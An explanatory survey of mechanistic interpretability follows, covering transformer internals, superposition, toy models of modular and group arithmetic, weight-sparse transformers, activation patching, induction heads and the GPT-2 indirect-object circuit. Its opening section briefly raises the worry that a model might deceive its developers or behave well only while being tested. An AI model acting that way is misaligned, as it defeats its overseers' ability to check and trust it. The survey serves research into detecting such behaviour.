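# Mechanistic interpretability as a young research field: what is known, what is open, and how much is unexplored

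## What the field tries to do and where it stood in 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what computation the numbers inside a trained neural network carry out, and how that computation produces the network's behaviour. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the field its first explicit definition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where they compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program's machine instructions. The field's name dates from 2020, and most of its work on language models dates from 2021 or later. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. People who worry that a model might deceive its developers, or behave well only while being tested, want a check that does not depend on the model's output.

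### Why a network is opaque when nothing in it is hidden

A person writes the source code of an ordinary program, but nobody writes the computation that a neural network performs. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chris Olah, who coined the field's name, explained that engineers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and training goes straight from that objective to a finished set of parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." People choose the architecture and the data, and they write the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce errors.

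Olah pointed out that researchers have much better access to an artificial neural network than neuroscientists have to a brain. Network researchers can read the strength of every connection, record every neuron on as many inputs as they like without damaging anything, and give a colleague an exact copy of the network. The difficulty is that the numbers have no labels. A connection of strength 0.37 between two neurons can't be interpreted until someone knows what both neurons respond to.

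Testing alone can't show how a network behaves on every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length and no test set comes near covering them. Two networks can agree on every test but compute their answers differently, and one of them can then fail on other inputs. Programmers face the same problem with large programs, and they deal with it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though large models have hundreds of billions of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Olah extended the analogy by comparing parameters to a program's instructions, and the numbers the network computes while processing an input to the computer's memory. A reverse engineer has to work out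 how raw memory divides into variables before making sense of it. Olah thought that finding the equivalent division inside a network was arguably the central task of the field, and expected the whole job to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For example, a competent model continues the prompt "President Barack" with "Obama". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token, the unit of text that the model handles.

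A model's *weights* are the parameters set during training, and they are the same for every prompt. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a given prompt.

The model first uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total that each later part of the model adds to, and it does no processing itself.

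The additions come from a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96), each with an attention part and an MLP part. Each attention part contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At the position of "Barack", a head assigns a share of attention to each position so far, mixes the vectors at those positions in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the running total. This can give the "Barack" position the information that the previous word was "President". One set of weights determines where a head takes information from and another determines what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

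An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original length, which is added to the running total. The entries of the longer list are the *neurons*. MLP layers often seem to supply learned facts, such as which surname goes with a first name.

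After the last layer $L$, the residual stream at a given position is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup table, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ added and $m_k$ is what its MLP layer added. A final matrix turns $h_L$ at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Obama" should come out on top.

The sum makes analysis possible because it lets the score for "Obama" be split into one share per component, apart from a rescaling step that analysts usually treat as a constant factor. One share comes directly from $h_0$ without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues noted that this direct path mostly records which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any effect of the word "President" on the score must pass through an attention head, because only attention heads move information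 from one position to another.

The same arrangement also makes the stream crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count about 100 neurons in earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and all of these neurons have to pass information through it to just as many neurons in later layers.

### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

In its working sense, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image, but the exact definition is disputed. If a feature has to be something a person can put into words, the definition excludes anything the network represents that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, "contains a car or a cat" is as good a feature as "contains a car", which seems wrong. Olah also considered defining features as whatever a network would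 give its own neuron if it had enough neurons, but conceded in the 2023 talk that he still had no compelling definition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that cannot be broken down further. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, requiring that a feature's activation both predict a concept and affect what the model does with that concept. A pattern that tracks French text perfectly, but makes no difference to the output when someone alters it, meets the looser definitions but not the causal one, so the number of features found depends on the definition used.

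A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard early examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron in that network detects cars. It has positive incoming weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. A researcher who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read these weights as a description of a car. This interpretation is falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes.

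But many neurons, called *polysemantic neurons*, have more than one meaning. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that no shared visual detail explains this. Circuits are much harder to read when such neurons connect to each other. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which researchers cannot consider separately.

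Two hypotheses offer a way out. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may run across many neurons at once. In the strong version this holds for all features, and the activations $h(x)$ on an input $x$ are approximately a weighted sum of directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The weak version of the hypothesis claims only that some features are represented this way. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can measure a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction, and strengthen or suppress it by adding or subtracting that direction.

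The *superposition hypothesis* is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. Features along such directions interfere with each other only slightly, and if each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together.

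For example, a network can represent three features with two neurons by placing the features' directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, projecting onto its direction gives 1, and projecting onto either of the others gives −0.5. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then removes the error. When two features are present at strength 1, projecting onto either one's direction gives 0.5, half its true strength. The network can thus represent a third feature, with errors only when features occur together.

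Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes. Features might not align with individual neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, or noise during training might favour spreading each feature redundantly over several neurons. Barez and colleagues, writing in 2026, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whether it occurs matters for the most ambitious safety goal that Olah described in 2023, which is to be able to say that "nothing in this model would make it deliberately do X in any situation". To say this, a researcher needs the complete list of features, and superposition would hide some of them.

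### Where the field and its name came from

People looked inside neural networks long before the field had a name. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton described learned concepts spread over several units, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how a small network's internal state changed as it read a sentence word by word. In the 2010s researchers displayed what the layers of image classifiers respond to, and found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or line length. Still, the conventional view for decades was that networks were black boxes and would stay that way, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalled in 2025.

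*Zoom In* opened a series of articles on image models, most of them by researchers at OpenAI. It made three claims, which it presented as deliberately speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal. Several of the people involved then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned to language models. They started with transformers of at most two layers and left out MLP layers because they had made much less progress on those than on attention.

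Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output and were then the dominant method for image models. The distinction made much less sense for language models than for image models, because researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016, using methods that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability would recognise, and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers often came from AI safety and published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. When they began submitting to academic conferences, the older community complained that they were reinventing its tools.

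Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. It can refer to work that establishes causes inside a network, any work that examines a network's internals, anything the mechanistic interpretability community produces, or all interpretability research on AI. The boundaries have stayed vague. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), academia has not broadly adopted the term, and many people now apply it to training simple classifiers on activations, a practice older than the field. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, use a strict definition that requires the work to engage with the internals and support causal claims by intervening on them.

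### The position in 2024

By 2024 researchers had explained a few very small networks more or less completely, including one that does addition as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They had also traced a handful of behaviours in real language models to particular components. For example, certain attention heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and a larger group of heads in GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Researchers had extracted millions of candidate features from models with billions of parameters by using sparse autoencoders. These are second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. The features are called candidates because a direction in the list may or may not match anything the model uses.

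The complete explanations were of networks that nobody uses, while the long lists came from models of practical interest but did little to explain how the listed parts work together. The lists also relied on the assumption that features are linear, which already had a counterexample. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes features for the days of the week that lie on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

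The field also had no agreed test of success. In 2020, Olah and colleagues complained that interpretability researchers shared no standard for judging one another's results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies with human users, while Olah's group favoured small falsifiable claims about a given network, as in biology. Four years later, Bereska and Gavves still called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacked settled concepts and methods. In 2026, Barez and colleagues rank evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems and observe that researchers often accept an explanation because it is intuitively plausible. Without a shared standard in 2024, two competent people could look at the same circuit and disagree about whether it explained most of a behaviour or a small part of it.

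### The green-field claim

Many of the field's researchers drew an encouraging conclusion from all this. They called mechanistic interpretability a green field, a good place for a newcomer to start. The claim combines three premises:

- **Importance.** Knowing how models compute their outputs would make a real difference to the safety of advanced AI.
- **Few people.** The number of researchers at work is small for a problem of that size.
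- **Easy gains.** Much valuable work remains that a newcomer could do quickly and without a large computing budget.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Most work in the field takes importance for granted, but Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. The number of people in the field depends on who is counted. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) drew on discussions among researchers from five organisations and some independents, which suggests a small field. But Saphra and Wiegreffe described dramatic growth two years later, and the total is higher still if it includes language researchers who do similar work under another name. Saphra and Wiegreffe's complaint about reinvention also bears on the premise of easy gains, because others had already studied some of the problems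 that looked untouched to newcomers. And a result can be quick to get but irrelevant to safety, so a long list of open problems is weak evidence that the problems matter.

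## Small networks explained from end to end

The best evidence that researchers can reverse engineer a neural network comes from networks small enough to run on every possible input. Researchers can check an explanation of such a network against all of its outputs, so they don't have to guess what a test set left out.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons.

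There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. They trained for 40,000 *epochs*, or passes over the training data. They used *weight decay*, a common setting that keeps shrinking every weight, so that only weights that help reduce errors stay large.

The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but still failed on the others, so at that point it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Power and others first reported it in 2022, also in small transformers doing arithmetic. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), grokking was soon found in other kinds of network too, although some people had suspected it was specific to transformers.

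From the finished network's weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 as marks around a dial, so that adding a number means turning the dial. The network uses several dials at once. Each has a frequency $k$, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around it, and one step along the sequence turns it by the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has three steps:

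1. A lookup table turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, its position on each dial, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these numbers together and combine the products into the position of $a+b$ on each dial, following the standard school formulas for the sine and cosine of two angles added together.
3. The last matrices turn each dial back by every candidate answer $c$ and add up the results:

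$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. The network that the researchers studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For 100 + 20 and $c = 7$, the bracket is 120 − 7 = 113, which is a whole number of turns on every dial, so every cosine equals 1. For any other answer, no dial makes a whole number of turns, so the cosines are below 1, though sometimes only slightly. On a dial with $k = 1$, the marks for 7 and 8 are neighbours, and 8 scores 0.998. A faster dial moves 7 and 8 further apart but creates a near tie elsewhere. With $k = 14$, eight steps make 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113, so the answer 15 scores 0.998. Adding several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out because their near ties fall on different answers. The table shows this with equal weights for the five frequencies (the real weights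 differ somewhat).

| Candidate answer | $k=1$ alone | $k=14$ alone | Sum of the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 23, which ties with 104, so the correct answer wins by a wide margin.

Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by replacing parts of the network with what it predicted, since finding waves in the weights doesn't prove that the network adds in this way. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in one frequency. Substituting the formula for all 433 raised the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises, by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss a lot, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so what the explanation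 left out was mostly noise that made the answers slightly worse. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied.

The algorithm also explained the sudden jump. The researchers measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circular algorithm gradually formed while performance on new questions stayed poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the jump came during this last phase. This is encouraging for safety work, because the change was visible inside the network thousands of epochs before it showed in behaviour. But the researchers could only define these measurements after working out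 the finished algorithm, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

### Three accounts of the same network

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a collection of operations in which any two combine into a third and each has another that undoes it. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group. Three teams studied small networks with one hidden layer of neurons that had learned to combine two such reorderings, and each later team found a gap in the earlier explanations.

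Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the dial algorithm. Mathematicians can represent a group by assigning a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$, so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. For modular addition the matrices are rotations. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

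$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. For rotations it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the formula from modular addition. In their main network, scores built from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the real ones.

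Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network multiplies matrices. They saw that most neurons take only a few distinct values before the nonlinear step, and that these values sort the reorderings into classes, which mathematicians call cosets. A typical neuron checks, for example, whether the combined reordering puts object 5 in first place. Each of the two reorderings contributes a number, and the numbers cancel if and only if object 5 is in first place. Twenty-five such checks, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any reordering.

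The team then tested this by altering the network. Swapping the lookup tables for the two inputs cut accuracy from 99.99% to 1%, as expected. Replacing the nonlinear function, which sets negative numbers to zero, with one that drops the minus sign made the network more accurate than the original. Unlike the matrix account, the coset account explains this odd result. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts equally well.

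Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network performs the multiplication step. Stander and colleagues had shown when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but many other weights would produce the same cancellations and still give wrong answers on other inputs. Wu and colleagues found that each representation has a small set of vectors that its matrices only permute. In the most common case, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair.

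This explained why the networks in the first paper, by Chughtai and colleagues, learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the rarer representation has ten members, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which they turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, and the program ran about three times as fast as checking every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the networks. The new explanation also failed for roughly half of them, and the team claimed to understand only the rest.

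The most worrying result for the field is that an explanation can pass careful causal tests and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction. Researchers studying language models rely on such tests, usually without a complete list of inputs or a mathematical theory of the task to check their explanations against.

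The sequence gives some support to the claim that newcomers can make progress with few resources. Three of the five people who wrote the modular-addition paper were independent researchers, as were three of the four who wrote Wu's, and the networks are tiny. The sequence also shows that a problem can stay open long after it was supposedly finished. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extended the theory of how such representations emerge in training so that it covers arbitrary finite groups. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which representations a given network uses only after training it. This matters because two networks with equally low loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they learned different algorithms.

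### Five features in two dimensions

In the group studies, researchers started from a task and looked for an unknown algorithm. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead chose the features to see how a network would store them. They wanted to know whether superposition occurs in a trained network, since they knew of no clear demonstration.

Their simplest network receives five numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature. It has to squeeze them into two numbers and then recover the original five:

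$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ holds the five features, $h$ is the two-number summary and $x'$ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction in the two-dimensional space, so a researcher can plot all five. The training error weights some features more than others. The researchers then varied *sparsity*, which is how often a feature is absent.

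When every feature is always present, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When features are absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If only one feature in a pair is present, the reading for its opposite is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both.

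At 90% sparsity all five features fit, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement is less clean because a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. ReLU removes the reading of −0.81 on each of the two far directions, but not these positive ones. A negative offset can suppress them, but it also hides the neighbours when they are weakly present.

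Sparsity matters because most of the error comes from inputs where several features are present at once. If the features occur independently, two or more of the five appear together on about 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but on only about 8% at 90%. Once features are sparse enough, these occasional errors do less harm than leaving a feature out.

The experiments showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training and when to expect it. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of features stored in superposition, but they called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In the toy model, the researchers choose the features, set how often they occur and make them occur independently. Nobody knows what the features of a language model are, how often they occur or whether they occur independently. Whether superposition explains the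 polysemantic neurons found in language models is a separate question.

### Networks trained to be readable

If ordinary training produces networks that are hard to read, researchers can change the training or skip it. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a human-written program directly into a transformer's weights. The resulting network is readable, but studying it reveals little about what networks learn through training. In 2022, Elhage and others changed the activation function, which increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept. By 2026, Barez and colleagues could list several families of such methods, including ones that limit how many features are active, how many weights are nonzero or how widely attention spreads.

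The most detailed results come from networks trained with almost all their weights set to zero. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

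To measure the benefit, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

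The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether they are single or double. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted two ways this method would fail. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and a very long list should dilute the average until a nested list looks flat. Both caused errors in the sparse model, and dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Because the explanation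 predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen, these results support it better than a tidy diagram would.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

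Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on line endings, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

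Their three worked examples were also chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a broader measure by testing how many single weights have a short description of when they matter. They delete a weight, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write candidate rules for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then test the best rule on new text. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

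By their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao's model passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories. The rate was 1.5% in that model's dense twin and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. The advantage over dense models is large and survived the researchers' checks, but most of the nonzero weights in the most readable networks available still have no short description. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. Other researchers have since begun to use such models to test the field's own methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, presents one as a controlled testbed.

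### Why success on small networks may not carry over

Stander and colleagues listed the advantages they had over anyone studying a real model: they could run every input, each input had one correct answer, and mathematicians had studied the task's structure for more than a century. They still found the work difficult. Ordinary language offers none of these advantages. There is no theory of what the right algorithm for continuing a news article would look like, so a researcher is less likely to recognise it and has fewer ways to notice a mistake.

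The tasks are also unusual because they need only one kind of computation. Nanda and colleagues pointed out that larger models solve harder problems with more and bigger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. The work grows quickly even in the sparse models. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to follow. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and components that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217.

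Small networks could still help researchers learn what to look for in large ones if both use the same solutions. Chughtai and colleagues distinguished a strong and a weak version of this idea. In the strong version, networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak version, they share only general principles and apply them differently. The group experiments support the weak version, because the networks used different selections from a common set of representations. If that is also true of language models, studying one model can suggest hypotheses about another, but researchers have to test each hypothesis again in the new model. One encouraging case is the bracket trick, which also fooled dense models.

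Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Every network in these studies worked in a way that a person could describe in a few lines once they had found it, and the researchers had mostly picked the tasks for that reason. Explaining these networks therefore can't show how much of a large model's behaviour has such a short explanation.

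## Tracing single behaviours inside language models

To study a real language model, researchers pick one behaviour that a short prompt reliably produces, then alter the network's internals to find out which parts the behaviour depends on.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment is *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiment also needs an altered prompt that is as similar as possible but has a different answer. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" provides one. The right answer is now "John", and every other word keeps its position. The procedure has four steps:

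1. Run the model on the original prompt, save every activation, and record the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the altered prompt and record the same difference.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. This could be the output of one attention head at the last word. The rest of the model computes as usual.
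4. Record the difference again, then repeat with another activation.

The usual summary is the share of the gap that the copied activation closes:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{clean} - \text{altered}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose the difference is +3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the altered run. If copying one head's output raises the difference to −1.4 in the altered run, that head recovers 2.1 of the 7-point gap, or 30%.

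Researchers also do this in reverse, copying activations from the altered run into the clean one to see which of them disrupt the model's answer. The two directions can give different results. If two attention heads do the same job, restoring either one may bring back the right answer, even though corrupting either one alone changes nothing.

A related method, *ablation*, overwrites an activation with something uninformative, such as zeros, random noise or the activation's average over many prompts. Using the average disturbs the model less than using zeros, because later parts of the network may rely on the activation's usual level. It removes only the information that varies between the prompts.

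Every result depends on which prompts the researcher compares. Both prompts above call for a name, so patching between them can't show how the model works out that a name should come next.

### Induction heads

The most widely studied mechanism in language models needs only two attention heads, in different layers. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" from the earlier mention alone. When the model processes "Sally", a *previous-token head* records in the residual stream at that position that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an *induction head* in a later layer finds the position whose record matches the current word and copies the word at that position into the prediction. In general, the pair completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it isn't recalling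 phrases from training.

Researchers first found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) then claimed that these heads play a major part in *in-context learning* in general, in large models as well as small ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. The paper conceded that earlier work had been vague about what counts as an induction head, using the name for a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together.

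A later experiment supports the claim for models of moderate size. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it evidently had some other way to do part of the task. Zeroing heads can damage a model for unrelated reasons, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm. The result covers only one kind of artificial task.

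In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a partial theory of how the mechanism forms, based on a modified transformer trained on a minimal version of the task. They prove that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and find in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the prompt's length.

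### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known circuit study of a language model. The team, mostly at Redwood Research, studied how *indirect object identification* works in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the average margin was 3.56 points.

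The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used a refinement called *path patching*, which changes what one head sends to a chosen destination and leaves its effects through other heads alone. They first looked for heads that directly raise or lower the two names' scores, then for heads that influence those, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | Role in the example |
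|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first "John" and records where it was |
| Previous token | At "went", records that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses the record at "went" to give the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the last word, passes this signal on and turns the name movers away from "John" |
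| Name mover | At the last word, attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Attends to names in the same way but lowers their scores |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

The heads thus carry out a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself. The induction heads contribute to that position signal here instead of predicting the next word, so a head's usual function isn't enough to tell us what it does in every circuit.

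Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. It passed one, passed another although some of its components contributed very little, and failed the hardest version of the third.

To test *faithfulness*, or whether the circuit works alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. The preference for the right name fell by 0.46 points, leaving 87% of the original preference. They also tested *minimality*, or whether the circuit needs every head in it, and found that each head made a difference of at least 1% under some combination of removals.

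A circuit is *complete* if nothing is missing from it. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the whole model should affect both alike, and it did for random selections and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst selection, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 points apart, which is 87% of the original 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had scored about as well on faithfulness, so a circuit can be faithful by this measure and still have large omissions.

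When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the preference for the right name dropped by only 5%, because other heads, the backup heads, began copying the name. A researcher who had started with that knockout might have decided that the name movers were unimportant. Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

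The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers. GPT-2 small can still do the task if it loses any one MLP layer after the first, but not if it loses all of those later layers together. What they contribute is still unexplained.

Even so, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model rules out whichever name is repeated, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

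### Automated search and unstable scores

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers wrote programs to do it. ACDC, published by Conmy and others in 2023, goes through the connections between components from the output back to the input. It replaces what passes along each connection with the value from an altered prompt. If the output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection. The connections left at the end form the circuit. Other programs save time by estimating the effects of these replacements from gradients, or by training a mask that switches off as many components as possible.

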